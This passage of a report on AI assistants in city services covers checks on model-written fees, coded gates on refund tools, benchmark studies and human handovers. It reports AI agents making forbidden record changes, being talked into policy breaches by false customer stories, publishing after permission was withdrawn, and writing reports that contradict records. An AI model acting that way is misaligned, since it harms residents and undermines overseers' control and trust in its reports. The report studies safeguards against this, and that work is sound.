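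Cruz Degante tested the check by planting wrong figures in 40 answers. The check caught all 40 and accepted all 40 clean answers. The analysts then read all 40 answers that the model had written for residents during the two months and found no invented amounts. Three left out a side note, but none changed a cost or a requirement.

In those two months, the small model and its instruction produced 40 answers without an invented fee, so the check never had to reject one. This record is therefore evidence about the model and its instruction, and only the planted errors test the check.

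### What forty clean answers can show

No invented fees in 40 answers does not mean that the rate is zero. Suppose the model invents an amount in a share *p* of its answers. The chance that one answer is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that 40 independent answers are all clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>40</sup>. The upper end of a two-sided 95 per cent confidence interval is the value of *p* at which this chance has fallen to 2.5 per cent:

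(1 − *p*)<sup>40</sup> = 0.025

*p* = 1 − 0.025<sup>1/40</sup> ≈ 0.0881

The audit is therefore compatible with a rate of invented fees as high as 8.81 per cent. The true rate may be far lower, but 40 answers are too few to show it. A model that invented a fee once in every 50 answers would produce 40 answers with no invented fees about 45 per cent of the time.

Bringing the upper bound below 1 per cent would take 368 clean answers, or about 17 months at Tlaxcala's pace of 40 model-written answers in eight weeks. The calculation also assumes that later questions resemble the earlier ones.

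The bound applies only to answers the model writes, which were about a tenth of the traffic. A rate of 8.81 per cent among them would put an invented fee in just under 1 per cent of all replies. Sending most messages to templates thus limits the harm even if the model invents fees much more often than the audit suggested.

### Two fees in one record

An amount can appear in the official record and still be the wrong answer. Cruz Degante distinguishes four levels of validity:

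1. The figure occurs in the record that the system retrieved.
2. The figure belongs to the right item within that record.
3. The record describes the procedure that the resident asked about.
4. The record is up to date.

The numeric check covers only the first level, because it compares sets of amounts, and a set doesn't record what each amount is for. Suppose the water department's record lists a late fee of $45 and a sewer inspection at $120, and the model writes, "Your late fee is $120. The sewer inspection costs $45." The set of amounts is {45, 120} in both the reply and the record, so the reply passes, although both statements are wrong and the resident would pay $75 too much for her late fee.

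Solatorio's protocol is stricter. It stores each official value as a claim with an identifier, a description, a date and a unit. The model must attach an identifier to every figure it writes, and code compares the figure with that claim's value. If the model writes $120 but attaches the identifier of the late fee, which is $45, the code does not mark the figure as verified.

The operator decides how exact the match must be. In Solatorio's demonstration, the official growth rate of the Philippine economy was 5.69201612823412 per cent and the model wrote 5.69. The code flagged this because the demonstration required an exact match, but other settings would allow rounding. A city would want exact matches for bills. It would also want to block any figure that lacks an identifier, whereas the protocol displays such figures without a mark. Solatorio proves that the code marks a figure as verified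 only if it matches its claim, but does not measure how reliably models attach the identifiers.

Even this protocol can miss a swap. The model might write "Your late fee is", followed by $120 and the identifier of the inspection. The code would accept this because the figure matches its claim and the code does not check the words before it. The resident could find the mistake by opening the details behind the mark, but she would first have to suspect one.

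A template avoids the swap because a staff member has already written the words "late fee" next to the gap for the late fee. Tlaxcala relies on templates for this second level of validity. The analysts also checked the 40 model-written answers for swapped fees and found none, which gives the same upper bound of 8.81 per cent on the rate of swaps.

At the fourth level, the system links each stored answer to a digital fingerprint of its record and discards the answer after 14 days. Neither measure helps if the official fee table itself is outdated.

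### Wrong procedures, abandoned menus and slow replies

Tlaxcala's errors were mostly at the third level. Cruz Degante tested the system on 200 queries drawn from past messages, 130 of which concerned procedures in the catalogue. The system ranked the right procedure first for 119 of these and got the other 11 (8.46 per cent) wrong. The remaining 70 queries were about services outside the catalogue, but six still received a specific answer. In an audit of 40 real answers, two came from a neighbouring procedure. A fee from the wrong procedure passes the numeric check because it occurs in the record the system retrieved.

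When Cruz Degante put the telephone directory and the procedures into one searchable table, the share of queries for which the right procedure ranked first fell from 91.54 to 85.38 per cent, because short directory entries outranked procedures with the same acronyms.

Irrelevant personal details in a message could also change the result. A query that began "I am a woman and I want to register my trademark" tended to shift the search towards welfare programmes. With a rule that removes such openings, the results matched in all five test pairs. When the detail was mid-sentence, they matched in only six of ten pairs. Two people who want the same procedure can therefore see different fees, even though code copies each fee exactly.

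The system shows a menu when it cannot tell which of several procedures a resident means. In production, 16 of the 30 residents who received such a menu (53.33 per cent) left without replying. All 14 who replied reached a suitable answer. This changes how well the system appears to perform. On the 200 test queries, it handled 103 correctly at once and could handle 83 more safely if everybody used the menu, which makes 93 per cent. If only 14 in 30 people use it, the total is

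103 + 83 × 14/30 ≈ 141.7

or 70.87 per cent of the 200.

Some of those who left may have found what they needed, since the menu shows the agency and the cost for each option. The right procedure was at the top of 70 of the 76 test menus for procedures in the catalogue. A simpler version without menus, which either answered or refused, handled 76.5 per cent of queries correctly at once but turned away 38 of the 130 valid requests, compared with four for the full system.

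Half of all replies took less than 0.665 seconds, but the slowest 5 per cent took more than 30.4 seconds. Answers written by the model took a median of about 20 seconds. The state runs everything on its own server without a graphics processor, partly because its data protection law prevents it from sending residents' queries to commercial cloud services. Two or three simultaneous requests were enough to create a queue.

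Even refusals took a median of 7.8 seconds, because the system often used a model to expand an unclear query before deciding that the request was outside its remit. Cruz Degante plans to check the remit first and expects this to cut the wait to 0.38 seconds. Reducing the other delays would probably require faster hardware or fewer calls to the model.

### A second reader

The loosest of the five techniques, which Handschuh and colleagues call the Read-Back Check, can catch the swapped fees. A second model receives only the finished reply and extracts the facts from it, such as the decision, the amounts and the dates. Code then compares these facts with those the rules produced. The second model should extract a late fee of 120 from "Your late fee is $120". The rules produced 45, so the host rejects the reply and sends the template.

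The check depends on a model reading correctly, so it gives less assurance than a template. Handschuh and colleagues require the reader to use a different model or a different prompt from the writer. A reader with the same model and prompt is likely to repeat the writer's misreading.

In one hackathon entry, a second model with 70 billion parameters checked the output and cut the number of instructions with a changed meaning from about 96 to about four of 2,078 (4.6 to 0.2 per cent). The figures again come from the developers' own result files. Handschuh and colleagues have not built the check into their own engine, and they do not report how many correct instructions it rejected. If the water department used a template as the fallback, a resident whose letter was needlessly rejected would receive a less warm one with the same facts.

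If code inserts the complete sentence about the fee, a second reader will find few errors in the figures. It would be more useful for catching a stray reassurance beside them, which neither the digit test nor the check against the record would detect.

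## Are refunds and work orders safer behind coded rules than in a prompt?

If a letter gives the wrong late fee, the billing record still shows the correct $45 and staff can send a correction. But if a model calls the billing system's waiver function, the tool call removes the fee from the record itself, and the next bill is based on the altered account. Tool calls that issue refunds or work orders carry the same risk.

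A city that lets the model run the conversation can protect its refund and work-order tools in two ways. It can write its fee rule into the prompt and rely on the model to apply it before each call, or it can put code between the model and the billing system to check every call before it takes effect.

### A gate on the fee waiver

A call passes through the gate in five steps:

1. The model outputs the name of a function and its arguments, such as the account and the amount.
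2. The host program holds the call back and hands it to the gate.
3. The gate looks up the account and tests the arguments against the record and the city's rules.
4. It returns one of three results: execute the call, refuse it with a reason, or send it to staff for approval.
5. The host carries out that result and reports it to the model, which can then answer the resident or propose something else.

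The gate for the waiver could look like this:

```
waive_fee(account, fee, amount, reason)

billing record unavailable                    -> send to staff
account is not the logged-in resident's       -> refuse: "wrong account"
fee is not an unpaid late fee on the account  -> refuse: "no such late fee"
amount differs from the billing record        -> refuse: "wrong amount"
another late fee in the past 24 months        -> refuse: "FEE-1: earlier late fee"
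none of the above                             -> execute
```

The gate checks the list in order and stops at the first line that applies. Suppose the resident with the flooded basement writes, "Please take the fee off. I can't cope with this tonight." The model proposes to waive $45 and gives "medical emergency in the household" as the reason. The account, fee and amount match the record, but the gate finds the late fee from eight months ago and rejects the waiver.

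The gate doesn't use the model's stated reason, so a more moving message would get the same result. The model receives "FEE-1: earlier late fee" and can explain it to her, but the gate cannot stop the model from telling her that the fee is gone.

If the city wants staff to consider hardship, it can change "refuse" to "send to staff" in the line about earlier late fees. Staff would then see every such request, including those from residents who don't describe their hardship well.

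### A simulated airline desk

Most tests of such gates use τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The model being tested receives the company's written policy and tools for looking things up and changing records. Another language model plays the customer. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) divides the tasks into those where the model should refuse a forbidden request and those where it should carry out a permitted one. A run succeeds only if the database ends up in the right state and the model has told the customer everything the task requires.

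The 50 airline tasks suit a test of gates because the booking tool cancels any existing reservation, refundable or not. The airline's policy document states twice that the tool does not check the cancellation rules, as *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out. A model can therefore break the policy without an error message. The shop's tools, by contrast, check many of their own rules.

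An average over single runs can hide unreliable behaviour, so researchers also estimate how often a model would succeed in several runs of the same task. If it succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, the estimated chance that *k* runs all succeed is

pass<sup>*k*</sup> = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. A model that gets a task right in four of five runs scores 80 per cent on single runs. For four runs in a row it scores C(4, 4) / C(5, 4) = 1/5, or 20 per cent. The stricter figure matters more to a public body, which must be consistent.

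### Four handwritten gates

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) wrote four gates by hand for the airline tasks. The most important one blocks a cancellation unless the fare, timing, insurance and flight status allow it. The others block mispriced baggage changes, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to any record the model has not yet looked up.

GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, succeeded in 74 of 250 runs (29.6 per cent) without the gates and 105 of 250 (42.0 per cent) with them. Reddy and colleagues repeated the comparison with 750 new runs on each side and got 30.8 and 43.1 per cent. Consistency improved more than the average success rate, with the estimated rate of five successes in a row rising from 8 to 26 per cent. In 78 per cent of the failures without gates, no tool had reported an error, so the operator would have had no sign that anything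 was wrong.

The cancellation gate accounted for nearly all of the gain. When the researchers compared blocked calls with the correct solutions, all 161 of its blocks were right. The baggage gate was wrong in 40 of 42 cases, stopping changes the customer was entitled to. In a trial with five gates, removing any gate except the cancellation gate raised the success rate. A city that writes a dozen gates should expect some of them to do harm and compare the blocked calls with real cases before relying on them.

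In one task, which resembles the plea about the late fee, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. All 16 runs with the gate handled this correctly, whereas no configuration without it did so in more than one run in 16. The gate uses the booking record, so the customer's story doesn't affect its decision.

Refusing a forbidden call does not ensure that the model completes the task, though. In another task, the model kept proposing blocked calls and failed all five runs. Gates also did not improve the success rate in the shop, where the tools already refuse many forbidden calls. The rate there fell from 62.5 to 57.8 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance, and a coding mistake that blocked corrected calls explains most of the drop.

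The same four gates raised the score of GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent. The comparison used 250 runs with the gates and 250 without them, with no repeats, and the gain could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 21 points. Reddy and colleagues tested the gates against an ordinary prompt and did not check whether a more forceful one would have achieved as much.

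### Gates from a policy document

Four rules are quick to write by hand, but a city's billing policy may run to dozens of pages. Several systems derive their checks from the policy document, and they differ in how much of that work a language model does.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model drafts the rules and people correct them. Its 45 rules cover 43 tools and are written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. In *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a model extracts rules from the policy, and ordinary code then finds the defective ones. ToolGuard generates a Python check for each tool. All three systems decide whether to allow each tool call without using a model.

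Two other designs still use a model as part of the check. In *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), a second model reads the whole conversation before each call that would change a record. The decision gate in *Think Before You Act* (2026) uses code for facts in the records and a model called Kev for questions about the conversation.

| System | Results from | Success without and with the check | Blocked calls | What the code leaves out |
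|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard | Sankar and colleagues | All three companies: 72.7% and 70.9% | Of 1,702 stops, 164 came only from over-strict rules and 72 from a software fault | Consent given in free conversation; anything the model writes |
| NOMOS | Yu and colleagues | Airline: 39.2% and 47.6%. Shop: 52.4% and 50.2% | A separate handwritten rule set disagreed with 0 of 228 airline refusals and 6 of 159 in the shop | Several clauses, including where a refund may go |
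| ToolGuard | Kang and colleagues | Airline, four runs in a row: GPT 5.4, 46% and 52%; Sonnet 4.6, 72% and 58%; Gemini 2.5 Pro, 48% and 44% | Blocked 71 to 79% of calls that would change a record | Much of what depends on the conversation |
| PolicyGuard | Kang and colleagues | Same test: 46% and 58%; 72% and 78%; 48% and 60% | Blocked 37 to 58% of such calls | Everything; a model makes each judgement |
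| Decision gate | *Think Before You Act* | Telephone company, three runs in a row: up 16.9 points on average. Airline: four models better, two worse | A check on handovers flagged 26% of them in airline runs that were otherwise correct | Questions about the conversation |

The rows cannot be used to rank the systems, because the tests used different models, tasks and numbers of runs. The figures for ToolGuard also come from the developers of a competing system. The shares of blocked calls for ToolGuard and PolicyGuard include calls that were correctly blocked.

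Five Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, made at least 33 forbidden changes in 1,390 runs without LeanGuard and none with it. The overall success rate fell slightly with LeanGuard, by an amount that chance could explain, but in the shop it fell from 73.9 to 66.0 per cent. When LeanGuard reported only that a call had not gone through, overall success was 68.9 per cent, two points lower than when it also reported which rule the model had broken.

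Lean's proofs show that the program applies the rules exactly as written, but not that the rules match the company's policy. Two of the 45 rules were stricter than the policy. LeanGuard refuses a call if it cannot obtain a fact it needs, whereas Reddy and colleagues let the call through if a gate crashes. Their approach avoids needless refusals, but a software fault then lets refunds go out unchecked, so the water department's gate sends such cases to staff.

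NOMOS shows what goes wrong if nobody checks the rules a model extracts. The shop's policy requires staff to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it, so no customer could have been authenticated. Of 79 candidate rules for the airline, 29 had structural defects of this sort. The system removed those, along with unstable rules and duplicates, and kept ten.

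A rule can also be well formed but misstate the policy. The telephone company's policy says to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. A development version of NOMOS instead produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by applying the rules to old conversations, where this one would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. A city could test its rules on past cases in the same way before it switches on a gate.

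With the defects removed, the share of record changes that broke policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent at the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent in the shop. The airline's starting figure is high partly because Yu and colleagues required a fresh "yes" for each change. It drops to 36.8 per cent if one "yes" may cover several changes announced together. Sankar and colleagues could not check consent in their runs without a gate, which helps to explain why they found so few forbidden changes.

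With the NOMOS gate, the model made 116 changes on the airline tasks, compared with 353 without it. It still succeeded at least as often, since most of the changes it no longer made were violations. On the shop tasks, more than half of the 40 remaining violations fell under two clauses that the rules didn't cover. One of these clauses governs which card or account may receive a refund, so a city would want its refund gate to cover it.

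### Conditions that depend on the conversation

Kang and colleagues count 43 requirements in the airline's policy, 29 of which depend on what the customer has said or what the model has already looked up. For example, the customer must explicitly agree to a booking after seeing its details. Two identical booking calls can therefore require different decisions, and a gate that checks only the call must get one of them wrong.

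ToolGuard seems to do worse on permitted requests. With Sonnet 4.6, a strong model that did well by itself, adding ToolGuard reduced the number of permitted requests completed in all four runs from 13 to 5 out of 26. *POLICYGUARD* attributes such losses to checks that cannot read the conversation, although *POLICYGUIDE*, by the same three researchers, says ToolGuard can use conversation history. With PolicyGuard, which reads the conversation, the model completed 15. When PolicyGuard's developers removed the dialogue from one version of the checker, no permitted task succeeded in 104 runs.

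But if a checker reads the conversation, false statements by the customer can also lead it to make errors. With GPT 5.4, PolicyGuard handled all 24 forbidden requests correctly in all four runs. That number fell to 21 when customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved their request, which was still better than the 18 the model handled correctly without a checker, with or without the false claim. PolicyGuard also needs a model call for every change to a record. In a reimplementation by Yu and colleagues, it made the simulations take 74 per cent longer, while NOMOS makes each decision in microseconds.

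The decision gate in *Think Before You Act* can object to a change only twice, and the model's third proposal takes effect without a check. This limit was meant to stop the gate from blocking a conversation forever, and all eight models improved on the telephone company's tasks. But the gate would be an inadequate safeguard for refunds, because a model could get a waiver through by proposing it three times.

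A city can avoid some of these difficulties by asking for consent outside the conversation. LeanGuard's design shows the customer the exact change on a separate screen and records the answer, which is valid only once and only for that change. A coded gate can check this record as easily as it checks a date. In the experiments, another model simulated the screen and sometimes recorded consent wrongly, so the results don't show how well a real button would work. Still, when a resident agrees to pay for a sewer inspection, pressing a button labeled "$120" would be less ambiguous than saying "yes, fine" in conversation.

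### Approvals that lapse

When a call is sent to staff for approval, the approval can be withdrawn before the model makes the call. Suppose a supervisor approves the $45 waiver at 8:00, a manager withdraws the approval at 8:05, and the model makes the call at 8:10. A gate that looked up the approval at 8:04 and stored the result would let the call through. The billing system would report success, because nothing about the account has changed.

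Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, found 17 published security notices about approval problems in three AI agent products already in use. In 12 of them, the approval never covered the action the software took. In the other five, the approval remained in force after a change that should have ended it, such as a rewritten script.

The proposed remedy, commit-time authorization, moves the decisive check to the moment when the change takes effect. At that moment there must be one complete justification for exactly this change, with five parts:

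- a live approval
- current facts, such as the amount and the state of the account
- completion of any earlier steps on which the change depends
- a match between the approved change and the requested one
- a route to the change that nobody has cancelled

All five must belong to the same justification. Suppose a supervisor approves waiving a $45 fee. Billing then corrects the fee to $90, and a colleague approves that waiver but withdraws the approval. A poorly written gate could accept one approval as live (the supervisor's) and another as matching the current amount (the colleague's), then waive the $90 although no valid approval covers it.

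The system that stores the change must run this check and make the change in one indivisible operation, because otherwise permission could be withdrawn between the two. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, AI agents were assigned to fix software bugs and publish the result, but their permission to publish to the live system was withdrawn partway through. All 12 publications went ahead without the indivisible check, and none did with it. In 11 of the 12 cases with the check, the agent published to a test system for which it had separate permission. The check added less than a thousandth of a second on average.

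The same study suggests that strong models may still need such protection, because they can apply a rule correctly to outdated facts. The prompt stated the authorization rule. Among the models tested, versions of GPT, Claude Fable and Claude Sonnet almost always stopped when they received a timely notice that something had changed. Without a notice, they mostly went ahead, even when they could have found the change by using a tool to look up the status.

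### Work that nobody proposes

A coded rule checks a tool call only when the model proposes one, so it can't catch a model's failure to open a work order for a basement.

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) studied what models do in public services without a precise task. They built four sets of files, for a participatory budget, hospital ward planning, a college course catalogue and waterway monitoring. Each set contained unfinished work, such as pending reviews and gaps in the records. They tested ten models, mostly small or older ones, in 2,400 runs.

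Given an open instruction such as "Explore the environment and decide what to do", the models read the records in 96.9 per cent of runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7 per cent. Telling them to look at the files and see what needed doing hardly changed this, and the nine models that the researchers could compare under both instructions worked on any of the unfinished business in only 3.1 per cent of runs. When told to summarise the files, the models produced something in 86 per cent of runs but read the records in only half.

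The researchers added Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the instruction to see what needed doing, and it was much more active. It took up unfinished work in 87 per cent of its runs, but in 35 per cent it wrote a file that contradicted the records. Attempts to test the limits of the environment were rare throughout, at 0.7 per cent of all steps. A gate on refunds would not have caught the more likely problems with these models, which were work left undone and reports with wrong figures.

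Omissions also explain why PolicyGuard hardly helped with the telephone company's tasks on τ²-bench, where GPT 5.4's score for four runs in a row went from 19 to 20 per cent. Those tasks often require the model to guide a customer through a sequence of repairs, and it can skip a step without making a forbidden call. PolicyGuide, a later system by the same researchers, tracks the conversation on a chart of the required steps and gives the model the next one. It reached 61 per cent. A rule such as SEWER-1 should therefore open the water department's work order itself, because a gate could only stop the model from opening a wrong one.

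### Does a strong model need a gate?

Some of the evidence favours relying on the prompt alone when the model is good. With only the policy in its prompt, Sonnet 4.6 refused correctly in all four runs for 23 of the 24 forbidden airline requests. Adding ToolGuard raised that to 24, but the model no longer handled eight permitted requests correctly. Newer models will probably make even fewer mistakes.

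In simulated interviews by Handschuh and colleagues, the model alone also did about as well as the hybrid on procedures of up to 48 questions, but it got only about half of the cases right at 96. The water department's procedure is much shorter, with three rules. But the interviews tested whether a model follows a long procedure, not whether a gate stops a bad tool call.

Neither design is consistently cheaper. In the long interviews, the two cost about the same at 64 and 96 questions, now that providers charge less for text a model has already processed. Before this discount was counted, the hybrid had seemed cheaper because it sends the model less text. In the review of five clean documents, the model alone was cheaper (0.28 cents against 0.72) and took a third of the time.

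A hybrid can be less accurate than the model alone. An open model with 8 billion parameters extracted 60 per cent of the values correctly by itself but 45 per cent in the hybrid, because a strict rule about quotations rejected correct answers.

The results are different for a city that cannot use the best models, perhaps because its data must stay on its own computers. Handschuh and colleagues tried six local models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. None reached the required accuracy when it applied the rules alone, but in the hybrid a model with 9 billion parameters reached it for single decisions. Step-by-step reasoning mattered more than size. With reasoning switched off, one model correctly decided 10 of 30 conversations on its own and all 30 in the hybrid.

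Asking the model to check itself helps a little. Kang and colleagues showed GPT 5.4 each of its proposed changes again, with the policy and a checklist. Its score for four runs in a row rose from 46 to 50 per cent, and reached 58 per cent when a separate model did the checking. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that a policy in the prompt does not reliably prevent violations. A guard model trained on examples cut the success rate of attacks by a further 40 to 44 per cent and refused fewer legitimate requests. Neither result involves coded rules, but both suggest that the check should be separate from the model that proposes the action.

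How much any of this matters depends on what one mistake costs. If a model wrongly allows a share *p* of forbidden requests, and the requests are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in *n* requests is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *p* is one in a thousand and the city receives 5,000 such requests a year, the chance of at least one mistake is 99.3 per cent. For the late fee, the city would wrongly grant about five waivers a year and lose about $225. It might reasonably accept that loss, though explaining it to the neighbours who paid would be harder. If the request is to cut off the water at a house where someone depends on medical equipment, five mistakes a year are unacceptable, and a model ten times as accurate would still make one every two years on average.

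The formula also makes the model look safer than it is, because requests are not independent. If a certain story gets fees waived, residents will share it, and the error rate will rise among the requests the city wanted to refuse. In Reddy and colleagues' cancellation task, models without a gate failed almost every time when given the false story, although the false claim of a supervisor's approval did not change GPT 5.4's score.

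A gate is safer because its code contains no path from "another late fee in the past 24 months" to "execute". That holds for every message a resident could write, provided that the billing record is right, the rule is the one the city wants and the waiver function can be reached only through the gate. Test scores could not establish this, since even the hybrid's 770 interviews without an error are compatible with an error rate of almost 0.5 per cent, by the calculation used for the Tlaxcala audit.

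A city can put the check inside the billing system, which Reddy and colleagues recommend where possible. The check then also covers calls from other software and from staff. If the assistant must never take an action, such as cutting off a household's water, the city can give the model no tool for it.

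## Who decides that a human takes over or a crew is sent?

A gate can stop a wrong refund, but when sewage is rising in the home of someone who depends on oxygen, doing nothing is the worse mistake. Emergency services faced this problem long before language models, and their solution resembles the water department's design. A written protocol sets the questions a 911 call-taker asks and the response to the call, while the call-taker chooses how to calm a frightened caller.

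### From answers to a priority

*DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the American procedure for medical calls so that it can be simulated. It lists 32 chief complaints, drawn mainly from the national training curriculum, and six phases of a call. The call-taker finds out where the patient is and what has happened, checks the scene for danger, sends responders, passes on new details, gives instructions such as how to do CPR, and ends the call once the responders take over. Lake County Emergency Communications in Indiana says that all its call-takers hold certificates in separate medical, fire and police protocols. Li and colleagues note that earlier studies found weaknesses in using such protocols to recognise cardiac arrest by telephone.

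Nurses who advise patients by telephone use a similar method, and their guidelines show exactly how answers become a priority. Each guideline covers one kind of complaint. It groups its questions under levels of care, from an immediate ambulance down to care at home, and the first "yes" from the top settles the level:

```
for each level of care, from most to least urgent:
    for each question at that level:
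        if the answer is yes  -> return this level
no question answered yes      -> no recommendation
```

A question can combine several conditions. One question, for example, is whether the patient is vomiting and the vomit contains red blood or black material, with an exception for a few red streaks that appeared only once. Answers later in the list can't lower the level, so a patient with both a minor and a grave complaint gets the response for the grave one.

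### A model that follows the nurses' guidelines

In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) had a language model carry out this procedure. Their system reads the note a nurse writes during a call and selects one of 314 guidelines. The model answers each question in that guideline with yes or no, and code then finds the first "yes", so the model never chooses the level of care itself.

The researchers tested the system on 566 invented cases that expert nurses had checked. They compared it with three other ways of using the same model, GPT-5.2:

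| How the system chose the level of care | Correct | Too low (under-triage) | Too high (over-triage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model chose freely | 47% | 10% | 44% |
| Model chose freely after a web search | 50% | 11% | 39% |
| Model chose with the guideline in its prompt | 90% | 5% | 4% |
| Model answered the questions, code chose (ALLMTS) | 95% | 4% | 2% |

When the model chose freely, it sent about 250 of the 566 patients somewhere more urgent than necessary. It also under-triaged more than twice as often as ALLMTS, so its caution did not make it safer. Repeating the question would not have helped much. In ten runs of the same 50 cases, scored on five broad levels of urgency, the model choosing freely got 12 cases wrong every time, while ALLMTS got 47 right every time.

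Giving the model the right guideline raised accuracy by 43 points, and having code choose the level added five more. The code also records which question determined the level, so a nurse can check that answer against the note.

These results probably overstate the system's accuracy, because the publisher of the guidelines wrote the cases, each to test one particular question. On two outside sets of cases, accuracy fell to 41 and 58 per cent. Clinicians judged those descriptions too thin to settle without a further question, but ALLMTS could not ask one and treated anything the note did not mention as absent. A resident's message to a water department looks more like these thin descriptions than like a nurse's note, and someone may need oxygen even if the message doesn't mention it. Janiszewski and colleagues are developing a version that can record an answer as unknown and then ask the caller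 or pass the case to a nurse.

### The strictest verdict wins

Handschuh and colleagues propose the opposite treatment of silence in their pattern Fail-Safe Union. Several checks each give a verdict on a scale from least to most cautious, and the most cautious verdict takes effect. With *n* checks,

outcome = max(*v*<sub>1</sub>, *v*<sub>2</sub>, …, *v*<sub>*n*</sub>)

For the water department, the scale could run from 0 (an automated reply) through 1 (a member of staff today) to 2 (a member of staff now). The department could use three checks: a list of keywords, a flag on accounts with registered medical equipment, and a model that reads the message. Suppose the resident had written, "Dad's machine is plugged in down there and the water is coming up." The message contains no keyword and the household never registered the machine, so the first two checks return 0. The model returns 2, and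 a member of staff takes over. If she had mentioned only the sewage, the model could have missed the danger, but a flag on the account would have revealed it.

Under a majority vote, she would have received an automated reply in both cases. Under the union, no check can cancel another's warning, so adding a check never makes the outcome less cautious.

The designer also has to define what happens when a check gives no usable answer. If the model times out or replies with a word outside the scale, code records a cautious verdict instead. A single careless line of code can defeat this safeguard. One program in the hackathon that Handschuh and colleagues examined recorded a reply in the wrong format as "clean".

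A hackathon entry that processed invoices gives some evidence that the model and the coded checks complement each other. In a blind test with 600 invoices that should not have been paid, the model alone paid 337 and the coded checks alone paid 174. When either could block a payment, the system paid 29. It would have paid about 98 if the two had made their mistakes independently, but it did better because they looked at different things. The developers later added more checks, and on another set the combined system paid none of 300 bad invoices and held up 7 of 200 good ones. These figures, like those for the other hackathon entries, come from the developers themselves.

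### A model that stopped one level short

One of the checks can be a rule that sets a minimum, which the model may exceed but not go below. Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti (2026), in *Governed Agentic Process Automation*, tested such a rule on employee onboarding, using 166 synthetic profiles supplied by a contact-centre company. The company's policy requires a person to approve access for any new manager or contractor who gets high data access, which applied to 43 profiles. The model chose one of three routes: standard, enhanced or human approval.

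Qwen2.5, a small model with 7.6 billion parameters, sent none of the 43 profiles that needed approval to a person. It put them all on the enhanced route, one level too low, so it had apparently detected a higher risk. It was still 74 per cent accurate on whether a person had to approve, because the other 123 profiles did not need approval. With the floor in place, all 43 went to a person, and recall (the share of cases needing approval that were sent for it) rose from 0 to 1.0.

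Llama 3.1, a model of similar size, erred in the other direction, sending too many profiles for approval. Without the floor, it sent all 43 that needed approval and 10 that did not. The floor could not correct this because it can only raise a verdict, and in the run with the floor, 8 profiles still went to a person unnecessarily.

The prompt did not contain the company's policy, so the models had to guess the threshold. A model given the rule might well have applied it correctly. Recall with the floor was perfect by design, as Pacella and colleagues acknowledge. The rules alone also classified every profile correctly, so the models added nothing to the decision on this dataset. They would be useful only for risks that the policy's fields do not capture, such as the machine on the basement floor.

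The 74 per cent is still a useful warning against relying on overall accuracy. If 50 of a water department's 10,000 messages are urgent, a system that never hands anyone over to a human is right 99.5 per cent of the time but misses all 50.

### The cost of 10,000 messages

Every check that can call in a person will sometimes do so needlessly. Suppose the department's three checks have the invented rates below, and a staff member needs six minutes to deal with a false alarm.

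| Check | Recall | False-alarm rate | Urgent messages caught, of 50 | False alarms, of 9,950 | Staff time on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 60% | 2% | 30 | 199 | 20 hours |
| Account flag | 40% | 3% | 20 | 299 | 30 hours |
| Model | 90% | 1% | 45 | 100 | 10 hours |
| All three | 97.6% | 5.9% | 49 | 586 | 59 hours |

The union misses an urgent message only if all three checks miss it. If they err independently, its recall is

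1 − (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.976

A routine message avoids a handover only if all three checks leave it alone, so the combined false-alarm rate is

1 − (0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0589

Staff would receive about 635 cases, of which one in 13 is urgent. Compared with the model alone, the union catches about four more urgent messages and takes 49 more hours, or roughly 13 hours per extra message caught. The extra time seems justified if the message concerns a person on oxygen, but not if "urgent" includes slow drains.

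The checks differ greatly, which the average does not show. When added to the keywords and the model, the account flag catches less than one more urgent message and causes 290 more false alarms, or about 36 hours for each additional catch. A city should therefore judge each check by what it adds to the others.

The checks may not fail independently, so together they could catch more or fewer cases than that assumption predicts. Keywords and a model could both miss the same indirect phrasing. In the worst case, combining them would catch only the 45 of the 50 that the model catches alone. The account flag uses information that is not in the message, so it may be most useful where the other two fail.

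Failed model calls can create more work for staff than false alarms do. In the onboarding study, Llama 3.1 gave an invalid reply to at least one of its three questions for about 23 per cent of profiles. If a model failed that often on the department's messages and each failure triggered a handover, staff would get about 2,300 extra cases. Handschuh and colleagues describe a variant in which the rules' decision stands when a model call fails. With this variant, during an outage the department would miss anything only the model could have noticed.

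The union suits handovers better than dispatch. Handschuh and colleagues advise against it when the stricter outcome can do harm. A needless conversation takes six minutes, but a crew sent to the wrong house is unavailable to residents who need it. If each of the 586 false alarms sent a crew for two hours, the department would lose nearly 1,200 crew hours. It is better to let a rule such as SEWER-1 send a crew only on an accepted fact, such as sewage inside the home, and to pass weaker signals to a member of staff who can phone the resident to check.

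### Arlington's non-emergency line

American 911 centres have mostly introduced automation on their non-emergency lines. Arlington County, Virginia, was among the early adopters. Kane, the centre's operations manager, reports in *Use of AI for Non-Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs* (PSAPs are centres that answer 911 calls) that it processed 78,552 emergency calls and 264,414 administrative calls in 2022. Staff spent about three hours of each shift on fire-alarm notices and reports of towed cars.

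The county spent about 30 days recording why people called the non-emergency line and grouped phrases with the same meaning. It then built a workflow for each common reason:

1. A greeting tells callers to hang up and dial 911 in an emergency, then asks why they are calling.
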